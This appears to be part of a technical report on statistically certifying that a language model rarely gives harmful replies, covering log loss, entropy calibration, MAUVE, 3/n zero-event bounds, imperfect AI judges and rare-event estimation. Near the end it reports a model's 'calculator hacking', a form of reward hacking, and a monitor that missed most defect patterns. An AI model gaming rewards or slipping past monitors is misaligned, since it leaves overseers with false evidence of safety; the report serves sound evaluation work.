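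−log q(x) ≤ −log p(x) + log 100

The log loss rises by at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.2% of the illustrative imitator's 2,500 nats. But 99 out of 100 replies are gibberish, and the total variation distance from humans is about 0.99.

The penalty is so small because one or two tokens of human text shift nearly all of the mixed model's weight from the noise to the perfect imitator. Suppose the noise consists of tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary of 50,000. A typical human token has a log loss of 2.5 nats under the perfect imitator and 10.8 under the noise source, so it is about 4,100 times as probable under the perfect imitator. One such token changes the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of noise to about 41 to 1 against it, and a second makes them about 170,000 to 1 against. The mixed model therefore incurs nearly all of the 4.6-nat penalty on the first token, and then predicts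 the human text almost as well as the perfect imitator does. When the mixed model generates its own text, however, the first token usually comes from the noise, and the same calculation then makes further noise nearly certain.

The noise could be anything, including the harmful reply, without making the log loss any higher. Somebody who read ten replies would notice the problem at once, but an assessor with only the log loss would need a better model's log loss to compare it with.

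An imitator can also have poor log loss but human-like output. If it stores its training replies and returns one at random, its output looks human because humans wrote it, but its log loss on any new reply is infinite. Theis and colleagues describe a version for images that adds imperceptible noise to each stored picture, which makes the log loss finite but still very poor. They also describe a model that returns a stored reply 99% of the time and otherwise uses the perfect imitator. Its log loss is again at most 4.6 nats worse than the perfect imitator's. Log loss therefore barely distinguishes a model that nearly always writes gibberish from one that nearly always writes like a human.

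Repeated replies can reveal that an imitator is copying from a small store. If the store held ten million replies, a sample of a million would contain about 50,000 matching pairs. If it were as large as the earlier list of 10¹⁴ replies, a sample of the same size would probably contain none. Copying is the lesser problem for the safety requirement, though, because the store contains only human replies and humans never write the harmful one.

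Theis and colleagues also show that the training objective affects which kind of error a model makes. They fitted a single bell curve to data drawn from a mixture of several. Minimising the forward KL produced a curve that covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there was no data. Minimising MMD or the Jensen–Shannon divergence produced a curve that fitted one part of the data well and missed the rest. A network trained on log loss that can't match humans exactly may therefore tend to write things that no human would, which is the more worrying error for safety.

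### Entropy calibration

An assessor can estimate the imitator's output entropy, H(q), by generating many replies from it and averaging −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the imitator assigns to reply x. For a perfect imitator, the output entropy and the log loss on human text both equal the human entropy, so they equal each other. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this comparison. A model is called entropy calibrated when its output entropy equals its log loss on human text.

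The comparison is especially useful because the assessor doesn't need to know the human entropy. It detects both extreme models above. The model that writes noise 99% of the time has an output entropy of about 10,700 nats per reply and a log loss of at most 2,505 nats. The model with ten million stored replies has an output entropy of at most 16 nats and an infinite log loss.

However, passing this comparison is weak evidence that an imitator's output matches a person's. In the email example, the imitator's output entropy is 1.055 nats, exactly equal to its log loss on each person. It is perfectly calibrated even for the predictable person, but its divergence from that person is 0.555 nats.

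### How a small divergence can cause a large drift

Let ε be the average forward KL per token, T the number of tokens in a reply and M the size of the vocabulary. Braverman and colleagues mix in a completely random reply with probability ε, so that no reply has a probability of zero. They then prove that the log loss and the output entropy per token differ by at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

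The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if a quantity lies between 0 and B, its averages over human and imitator replies differ by at most B√(2KL). The quantity here is −log q(x), which is at most T log M + log(1/ε) because of the random replies. The KL for the whole reply is at most (T + 1)ε, and dividing by T gives the bound. The bound grows like the square root of the reply's length because the divergence adds up as the reply gets longer.

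For the illustrative imitator, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token would allow a difference of 15 nats per token. This limit is uninformative, since the output entropy can't exceed log 50,000 = 10.8 nats per token.

Braverman and colleagues show that such a large drift can happen. Their example is a model that writes like a human but, at each token of a T-token reply, has a 1/T chance of switching to random words for the rest of the reply. With T = 1,000, its forward KL is at most about 1 nat per reply, yet 63% of its replies switch to random words and about 37% of its tokens are random. If humans have an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, the model's log loss is 2.501 nats per token and its output entropy is about 5.6.

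### Turning a measured gap into a lower bound

A difference between output entropy and log loss proves that the imitator diverges from humans, and another result of Braverman and colleagues shows by how much at least. Let f(x) be any number one can compute from a reply, such as its length or −log q(x). Reweight the imitator so that replies with a high f become more or less common:

q_α(x) = q(x) e^(αf(x)) / Z

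where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Let g be the difference between the averages of f for humans and for the imitator, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of f under all the reweighted models. The best choice of α then lowers the log loss by at least g²/(2σ²). The reweighted model acts as a rival that nobody has to train, and since its own divergence can't be negative,

KL(human‖imitator) ≥ g² / (2σ²)

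Suppose the illustrative imitator has an output entropy of 2,600 nats per reply, 100 more than its log loss. If the standard deviation stays at or below 300 under the reweighted models, the divergence is at least 100²/(2 × 300²) = 0.056 nats, or 56,000 times the tolerance. An assessor can avoid assumptions about the variance by using Pinsker's inequality instead. With one completely random reply mixed in per million, B is about 10,830 nats, and the divergence is at least 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, still about 40 times the tolerance. With a million independent replies from each side and a standard deviation of 300 for both, the gap has a standard error of only 0.42 nats, which is precise enough to detect a gap of 100.

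Braverman and colleagues measured large gaps in the language models of the time. The table gives perplexities, as their paper did, and also converts each gap into nats.

| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
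| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

If GPT-2's gap applied to every token of a 1,000-token reply, the assumption-free bound implies that its divergence would be at least 0.004 nats, about 4,000 times the tolerance. The true divergence is surely much larger, because the bound uses only one average.

### Why larger models still drift

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examined whether this problem disappears as models grow. It tested models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from Reddit and solutions to programming problems. Each model was tested on 5,000 examples from each dataset. For each example, it received the prompt, if there was one, and 128 tokens of human text, then wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

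The models' log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but their entropy per token on their own text kept rising. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in the largest models as in the smallest. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating the gap between entropy and log loss to the number of parameters. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. If these laws held, cutting the gap to a tenth would take about 2,000 times as many parameters for code and 10²⁰ times as many for text.

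They explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. Suppose the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r^a, and the model derails whenever it writes a word that appeared only once in training. After m training words, the probability of writing such a word is roughly proportional to m^(1/a − 1). If a is close to 1, as is typical of human language, more training hardly lowers this probability, because there are always new words that have appeared only once.

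| Dataset | Measured a | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 |
| Reddit stories | 1.114 | −0.10 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 |

The predictions are close to the measured exponents, but they cover only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues ask for tests on more. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is possible only if a is above 1, so the positive exponent for Wikipedia shouldn't be taken literally. The two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster with size than the older two, with exponents of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. The researchers suspect better training data is the reason, but details of that data are public only for Pythia.

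The articles and stories come from datasets published in 2017 and 2018, so contamination may have lowered the log loss on human text and widened the gap. Larger models usually memorise more, so contamination might also explain some of the lack of improvement.

A second possible cause of drift is that the network can't represent the human distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues note that researchers have long suspected this in robotics, where a self-driving car can slowly drift off the road. They prove that the error from next-token training grows with length in the worst case, and this growth seems hard to avoid with any practical method. For a simplified language model with fixed features, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can keep the growth very small. With only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce the growth factor from the length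 H to H/K for any constant K, but the running time rises steeply with K.

### Too much entropy or too little

A more recent study, *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026), seems to contradict these findings. In it, 18 models, most of which people use through a chat service, wrote essays about countries, capital cities, apples, mammals and physical constants. Their text had an entropy of 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech.

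The absolute figures can't be right. Shannon's estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter imply several bits per word, and some of the study's estimates for text written at high temperature were below zero, which is impossible. Scharringhausen extrapolated to unlimited context from counts of strings of up to six symbols, and he acknowledges that his samples were probably too small even for those. The comparison is also uneven, because thousands of essays written to the same instruction will be more repetitive than a collection of all genres.

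The direction of the result is plausible, though, and Cao and colleagues explain why. They mostly tested base models, which had only been trained to predict text, and sampled tokens from the models' unaltered probabilities. They also tested versions trained to follow instructions, and this training lowered the output entropy and raised the log loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect was greater for larger models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy, but this pattern didn't hold in every family. So compared with humans, base models tend to be too random and chat models can be too predictable.

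Lowering the temperature has the same effect. At temperature t, the system draws each token with a probability proportional to q^(1/t), so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. Cao and colleagues tried values from 0.8 to 0.95 and found that each reduced the entropy and increased the log loss. At some temperature, the entropy and log loss were equal. A developer could therefore pass a test of entropy calibration just by adjusting the temperature, even though this increased the forward divergence from humans. An assessor should always calculate the log loss at the same temperature as well.

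Calibration needn't make the log loss worse in principle. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probabilities of whole replies, instead of single tokens, to a suitable power would calibrate the model and improve its log loss, but this requires a sum over every possible reply. They also tested a correction that needs less computation. It looks one token ahead and penalises words that would make the next one less predictable, and it lowered the perplexity of one LSTM's output by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues describe another procedure that would calibrate a model without raising its log loss, but it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every token, which would mean 50 million predictors for the illustrative imitator.

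### Truncated sampling

Most systems deal with derailing by never using improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 95%. The system then scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This usually improves the text, but it deliberately changes the distribution away from the human one.

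Truncation that excludes few human choices at each token can still produce a large divergence over a whole reply. Suppose a perfect imitator is truncated so that, at each position, humans would choose an excluded token 1% of the time. A human reply of 1,000 tokens then avoids every excluded token with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, while the truncated imitator always avoids them. The total variation distance between their replies therefore rises from zero to at least 0.99996. The forward KL becomes infinite, as it does with any such cutoff. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) describes this penalty as perhaps too harsh for a system that otherwise writes well.

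It is also too harsh for safety, because never using a rare word harms nobody. Truncation makes a harmful reply impossible if the reply contains an excluded token, but more likely if it contains only common tokens. In the example with 1% excluded at each position, any 1,000-token reply with no excluded tokens becomes more likely by a factor of 1/0.99^1,000, or about 23,000. A safety certificate for the original imitator therefore doesn't cover the truncated one.

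### HUSE and MAUVE

Developers need measures that penalise both gibberish and a lack of variety. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposed HUSE, which is twice the error rate of a classifier that tries to separate human from machine sentences. For the best possible classifier, this equals one minus the total variation distance between the human and machine distributions.

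The best classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence, its probability under the model and its probability under humans, and labels the sentence "human" if the second is larger. For the first number, Hashimoto and colleagues use the model's log probability divided by the sentence's length. For the second, they ask 20 people to rate how typical the sentence is on a scale from 1 to 5. On short Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the comment's actual frequency. A simple classifier then labels each sentence based on its 16 nearest neighbours in these two numbers.

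They also calculated the score from the human ratings alone, which measures quality but not variety.

| System | Temperature | HUSE | Score from human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Online chat | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Online chat | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Single news sentences | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At the lower temperature, people could hardly tell the headlines from human ones, but the classifier was right 87% of the time because it also had the model's probabilities. By the formulas for classifier accuracy, the total variation distance was at least 0.74 and the forward KL at least 1.1 nats. Judges who read one reply at a time can't notice that a system always writes the same few kinds of reply.

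As with other classifiers, a low HUSE score proves that the model differs from humans, but a high score doesn't prove that it is close to them. Each score came from only 100 human and 100 machine sentences, so its standard error is up to about 0.07. The 0.86 for news sentences is therefore only about two standard errors below a perfect score. The method also suits short sentences much better than long replies. The log probabilities of 1,000-token replies vary by hundreds of nats, and raters couldn't express differences that large on a five-point scale.

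MAUVE needs no human judges. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, start from a mixture of human and machine text, r = λp + (1 − λ)q. They compute KL(q‖r), which is large if the machine writes things that humans don't, and KL(p‖r), which is large if humans write things that the machine doesn't. Both are finite even for truncated systems, because r includes everything that either side writes. Varying λ from 0 to 1 gives a curve of the points

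(e^(−c KL(q‖r)), e^(−c KL(p‖r)))

where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve and equals 1 only if p = q.

Since nobody knows p, Pillutla and colleagues estimate the curve from samples. They convert each text to a list of numbers with GPT-2, group similar texts into clusters, and compare how many human and machine texts fall into each cluster. In their experiments with 5,000 texts per system, the scores matched human judgements more closely than earlier measures did. The scores were better for larger models and for nucleus sampling.

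Most of MAUVE's problems come from grouping texts into clusters. This ignores every difference within a cluster, so it can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Pimentel and colleagues found that the clustered version is a poor approximation of the divergence it is meant to estimate. They attribute MAUVE's success to the clusters rather than to its new divergence curve, because older divergences calculated on the same clusters worked as well or better. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the scores, even though humans don't write that way.

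Other tests have produced conflicting results. Pimentel and colleagues found that rearranging the sentences of a text clearly affected its cluster, but *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) lists switched sentences among the errors that MAUVE misses with GPT-2 or RoBERTa features. The size of the change may explain the disagreement. With GPT-2 features, whether MAUVE detected some errors also depended on where in the text they occurred.

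*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a later study by MAUVE's developers, confirms that the choice of features matters and that simple counts of word sequences work poorly. It also compares MAUVE with the separate scores for quality and variety that researchers use for images. When those scores were applied to text, unrestricted sampling came out as the most human-like and nucleus sampling as the most varied, which is the wrong way round, while MAUVE's ranking of the systems was as expected.

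MAUVE is still unsuitable for the assessor's purpose. Its agreement with human ratings of quality doesn't necessarily mean that it can show whether the divergence is small, and a sample of 5,000 replies has only a 0.5% chance of containing a kind of harmful reply that occurs once in a million replies.

### Coverage

A newer measure explains why log loss is nevertheless useful to developers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as the share of human replies that are at least N times less probable under the model than under humans:

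Cov_N = probability, over human replies x, that p(x)/q(x) ≥ N

Forward KL is the average of log(p/q), whereas the coverage profile describes how the large values of log(p/q) are distributed. If the coverage profile is low at N, drawing on the order of N replies from the model and keeping the best will probably yield a good one, provided that humans write good replies often enough.

The model that writes noise 99% of the time has perfect coverage for any N above 100, because it gives every human reply at least 1/100 of the probability that humans give it. Among 1,000 of its replies, at least one almost certainly comes from the perfect imitator, and a developer who can recognise good replies will find it. This helps explain how a model with a good log loss but poor raw output can become a good chatbot.

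A small KL guarantees some coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). At a divergence of 1 nat, at most 17% of human replies are 1,000 or more times less probable under the model than among humans. But lowering the KL further doesn't always improve coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models to solve problems on graphs, the KL kept falling while coverage eventually got worse, as did the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. Choosing the version with the lowest KL gave a worse model than choosing with a tournament designed to favour good coverage.

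A model can also have good coverage despite a large KL. In the same task, the final KL grew in proportion to the length of the answers, but the coverage didn't change. Chen and colleagues prove that this growth can be unavoidable even for a model that has only one adjustable parameter and can match the data exactly. After training on n sequences of length H, any method that picks a value for this parameter has, for some data, at least a 25% chance of ending with a KL of H/(4n) or more. With a million training replies of 1,000 tokens, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats, or 250 times the assessor's tolerance. Even this one-parameter model would need at least 250 million replies to reach the tolerance.

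Coverage is less useful for safety because it concerns replies that humans write and the model might not. Humans have zero probability of writing the harmful reply, so coverage doesn't count it. An assessor would need the reverse: the share of the imitator's replies that humans are at least N times less likely to write than the imitator is. That share would include every harmful reply, whatever N is. But both versions depend on the unknown human probabilities, and Chen and colleagues point out that even their version can't be estimated in general.

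## Bounding rare harmful behaviour directly

A low divergence matters to the safety argument only because it makes harmful replies unlikely. The assessor can skip estimating the divergence and count harmful replies in the imitator's output. This requires no estimate of human entropy, and the imitator can produce as many replies as the assessor can check.

### Zero harmful replies in n samples

Let δ be the probability that a reply is harmful. The chance that n independent replies include no harmful one is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nδ). If δ were above 3/n, that chance would be below e⁻³, or 5%. An assessor who finds no harmful reply among n can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that

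δ ≤ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without it, a surgeon can rule out only risks above 1%.

For the illustrative limit of 10⁻⁶, the assessor needs 3 million replies, or 3 billion tokens. By comparison, the certificate that relies on realizability needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ human replies.

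An acceptable imitator can still fail the test. If its true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, there is a 78% chance that three million replies will include at least one harmful one. To pass nine times out of ten, its rate must be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ or lower. The assessor could instead allow one harmful reply, which raises the bound to 4.7/n and the required sample to 4.7 million. The assessor has to decide this beforehand, because someone who extends the sample whenever a harmful reply turns up will pass too many bad imitators.

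A Bayesian assessor starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible values of δ, and updates it with the data. If every value is equally likely at first, the bound is again 3/n, but another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.9/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such differences are a reason to base the prior on existing knowledge. That is sensible for a surgeon, but a developer and a critic of the developer would probably start from different priors.

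### What counts as harm, and in which contexts

The assessor has to define harm before looking at the replies. Otherwise, the assessor can change a count of one to zero by deciding that a borderline reply is acceptable.

The definition can list many harms. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several 3/n bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, adding the bounds for 20 separate harms gives 60/n. It is better to treat "any harm on the list" as a single event. If none of the 20 occurs, the probability that a reply contains any of them is at most 3/n, so a longer list needs no extra replies.

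The replies also have to come from different contexts. Suppose the assessor generates 1,000 replies in each of 3,000 contexts and finds no harm. If one context in 1,000 always led to a harmful reply, there would still be a 5% chance that the 3,000 included no such context. The test therefore bounds the rate of harmful replies at one in 1,000, whereas 3 million replies from different contexts would bound it at one in a million.

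Finally, the system has to stay the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies AI judges that monitor a model, explicitly requires that the model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, as well as the distribution of prompts, not change between certification and deployment. Changing the temperature or the cutoff for improbable tokens therefore requires a new count.

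### A judge that misses some harm

Reading three million replies at three minutes each would take people 150,000 hours, so another language model has to do most of the judging. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful replies. It then flags a reply with probability 0.9δ, and if it flags none of n replies, the bound is 0.9δ ≤ 3/n, or δ ≤ 3.33/n. The assessor therefore needs 3.33 million replies instead of 3 million. If the 90% comes from a test on 100 known harmful replies, the true figure could be as low as 84%, and the assessor would need about 3.6 million.

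False alarms are a bigger problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test a failure rate with an imperfect judge. Let TPR be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. The true failure rate is below α exactly when the flagged share is below

FPR + (TPR − FPR) α

If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, three million harmless replies produce about 300 flags. An imitator whose rate of harmful replies is at the limit of 10⁻⁶ would produce 2.7 more, while the number of flags varies by about 17 through chance. Even if the assessor knew the false alarm rate exactly, a completely harmless imitator would need about 335 million replies for an even chance of passing.

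The assessor can avoid this by having people read the 300 flagged replies, which takes about 15 hours. If none is harmful, the count is zero again and the bound is 3.33/n.

Without this second check, the assessor would have to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled examples. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, with a permitted failure rate of 25% and 100 human labels, every practical method had less power than a test given the exact error rates. Solving their formula for α gives the usual correction for a noisy judge, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this correction becomes unstable for weak judges because it divides by TPR − FPR. Reusing the error rates for a different model also assumes that they are the same for both models.

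*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. In one case the judge reported no defects, though it could recognise only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge caught a random 20% of harmful replies, a sample of 15 million replies would compensate for the misses. But if a judge never recognises one kind of harm, its results can't bound the rate of that harm, however large the sample.

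### Inputs that become more common after testing

Suppose that 1% of test inputs but 10% of deployment inputs are questions about medicines, and that the imitator gives the harmful reply only to these questions. Three million test replies then include 30,000 about medicines. If none of them is harmful, the rate among such replies is at most one in 10,000. The overall rate in deployment could therefore be as high as one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit.

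| Illustrative case | Replies needed, with none confirmed as harmful |
|---|---|
| Perfect judge, inputs as in deployment | 3 million |
| Judge misses 10% of harmful replies | 3.3 million |
| Risky inputs ten times as common in deployment | 30 million |
| Both problems | 33 million |

An assessor who knows which inputs will become more common doesn't need the larger sample. If they will be questions about medicines, drawing 300,000 of the three million test inputs from such questions is enough. No sample size helps with inputs that never occur in testing, such as those that follow an unprecedented event.

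OpenAI has tried drawing its test inputs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They used these responses to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release. Over three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Models also recognised these conversations as tests much less often than they recognise ordinary safety evaluations.

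The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training without doing the intended task). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, rather than changes in what users asked. An assessor who wanted to allow for a 21-fold error would need 63 million responses instead of 3 million.

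### Probabilities too small to count

To keep the total risk across a deployment of a million replies at 10⁻⁶, the risk per reply must be at most 10⁻¹². Checking that by counting harmful replies would take a sample of three trillion replies. Several methods can estimate small probabilities from far fewer samples, but each needs extra assumptions.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of the problem. They gave random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers, which always output the most probable next token. They tested methods for estimating how often a particular token came out, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples.

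The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered distribution where the event is more common, then weights each sample by its original probability divided by its altered one. Suppose an altered imitator writes every harmful reply 10,000 times as often as the original, so that the total rate rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1%. Among 10,000 replies, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a random error of about 10%. Counting harmful replies from the original imitator would take 100 million replies to be as precise.

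This works only if the alteration makes every form of the harm more common. If it leaves half of the harmful replies as rare as before, the sample will almost certainly miss that half. The estimate will then be half the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and calculates how often they would produce the rare output. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it is sometimes impossible to find an input that produces the rare output. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, the probability of any particular hash is easy to estimate, but nobody can find an input that produces it. The experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose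 tokens were independent of one another, so they did not test anything like a written reply.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching for inputs that produce the rarest tokens often turned up none, so the estimate was zero. They propose dividing the event into stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and a modest sample is enough to measure each stage. Their samples come from a distribution fitted to the network's internal activations, so errors in the fit affect the result. The method had less bias than the best earlier extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate. But the earlier method could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, and a safety assessor might reasonably prefer it.

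### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Newer studies estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with a version of the model altered to be less safe. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of whether a reply is harmful.

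They also found that rewording a harmful request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low for its paraphrases.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model to produce them while limiting how far it moved from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, they could check independently. In the family of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even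 counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. With errors that large, an assessor would want an estimate below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ before accepting that an event's probability is below 10⁻⁶. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the method is as accurate for harms that are harder to define.

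Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of harmful replies without altering the model. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy replies in the sparse groups and drop some in the crowded ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however they group the replies, but a bad grouping makes it less precise. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and one that grouped replies at random was about a fifth as efficient. Even with the best versions, estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the probability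 itself.

None of these three methods reduces the number of contexts the assessor must test. If harm were certain in two contexts out of a million, the imitator would exceed the limit, no matter how precisely the assessor had measured the rates in other contexts.

### Forecasting from fewer prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from tested prompts to a larger number of untested ones. They measure the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each prompt, then fit a curve to the ten highest values using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. On this curve, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

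Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Applying the same factor to three more tenfold steps gives 5 × (5/6)³ ≈ 2.9, so the forecast probability for the worst prompt in a million is about 0.0013.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were too low 34% of the time, so they can't serve as upper bounds. The tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, and the method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if users adapt their prompts to get around the model's defences.

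### Harms nobody listed

A certificate of imitation would cover harms that nobody has thought of, because a small forward KL limits how often the model gives any kind of reply that humans never write. A direct count covers only the harms that the assessor has defined and the judge can recognise. The certificate's wider coverage matters most when a capable system is used in new ways, because its possible harms are then hardest to list.

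But no feasible sample can establish such a certificate without strong assumptions, partly because rare human replies can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. Generating and judging three million replies for a direct count is feasible, and the count also covers harms that humans commit. If people write some kind of harmful reply once in 1,000 times, a perfect imitator does too, and a divergence of zero would not reveal it.

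If the assessor stores the replies, they can add a harm to the list later and have the judge check the same replies for it. The 3/n bound still holds if whoever defined the new harm had not looked at the replies. Samples from importance sampling are harder to reuse because they concentrate on the original harm. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of an event until it was nearly seven times as common, then reused the old samples. Estimates from the two importance-sampling methods were off by about 60% on average, while those from the better versions of their own method were off by 1% to 2%.

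An assessor can also search for unlisted harms. Williams and colleagues used an automated system to search the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and report that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. For GPT-5.4, they predicted in advance that no new misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% of traffic or more, a threshold 30 times the illustrative limit. According to OpenAI, the search covered only misalignment, not new kinds of disallowed content.

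Coarse divergence tests can help with this search. Suppose one in 10,000 of the imitator's replies is harmful in a way that is not on the list, so a million replies include about 100. People who read 3,000 of the million at random have a 26% chance of finding at least one. But if a classifier trained to separate human from imitator replies places half of the harmful ones among the 3,000 it rates least human, people who read those 3,000 will find about 50. The assessor can then add this harm to the list, have the developers correct the imitator, and count again on three million new replies. A rival model with a much lower log loss, or a gap between output entropy and log loss, is also a reason to look further, although neither identifies the harm.

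Using both methods is better than using either alone, because the count can rule out listed harms that occur more than about once in a million replies, and the divergence tests can reveal common differences that nobody listed. Both would probably miss an unlisted harm that occurs once in a million replies, because a classifier can't learn to recognise it from a single example.
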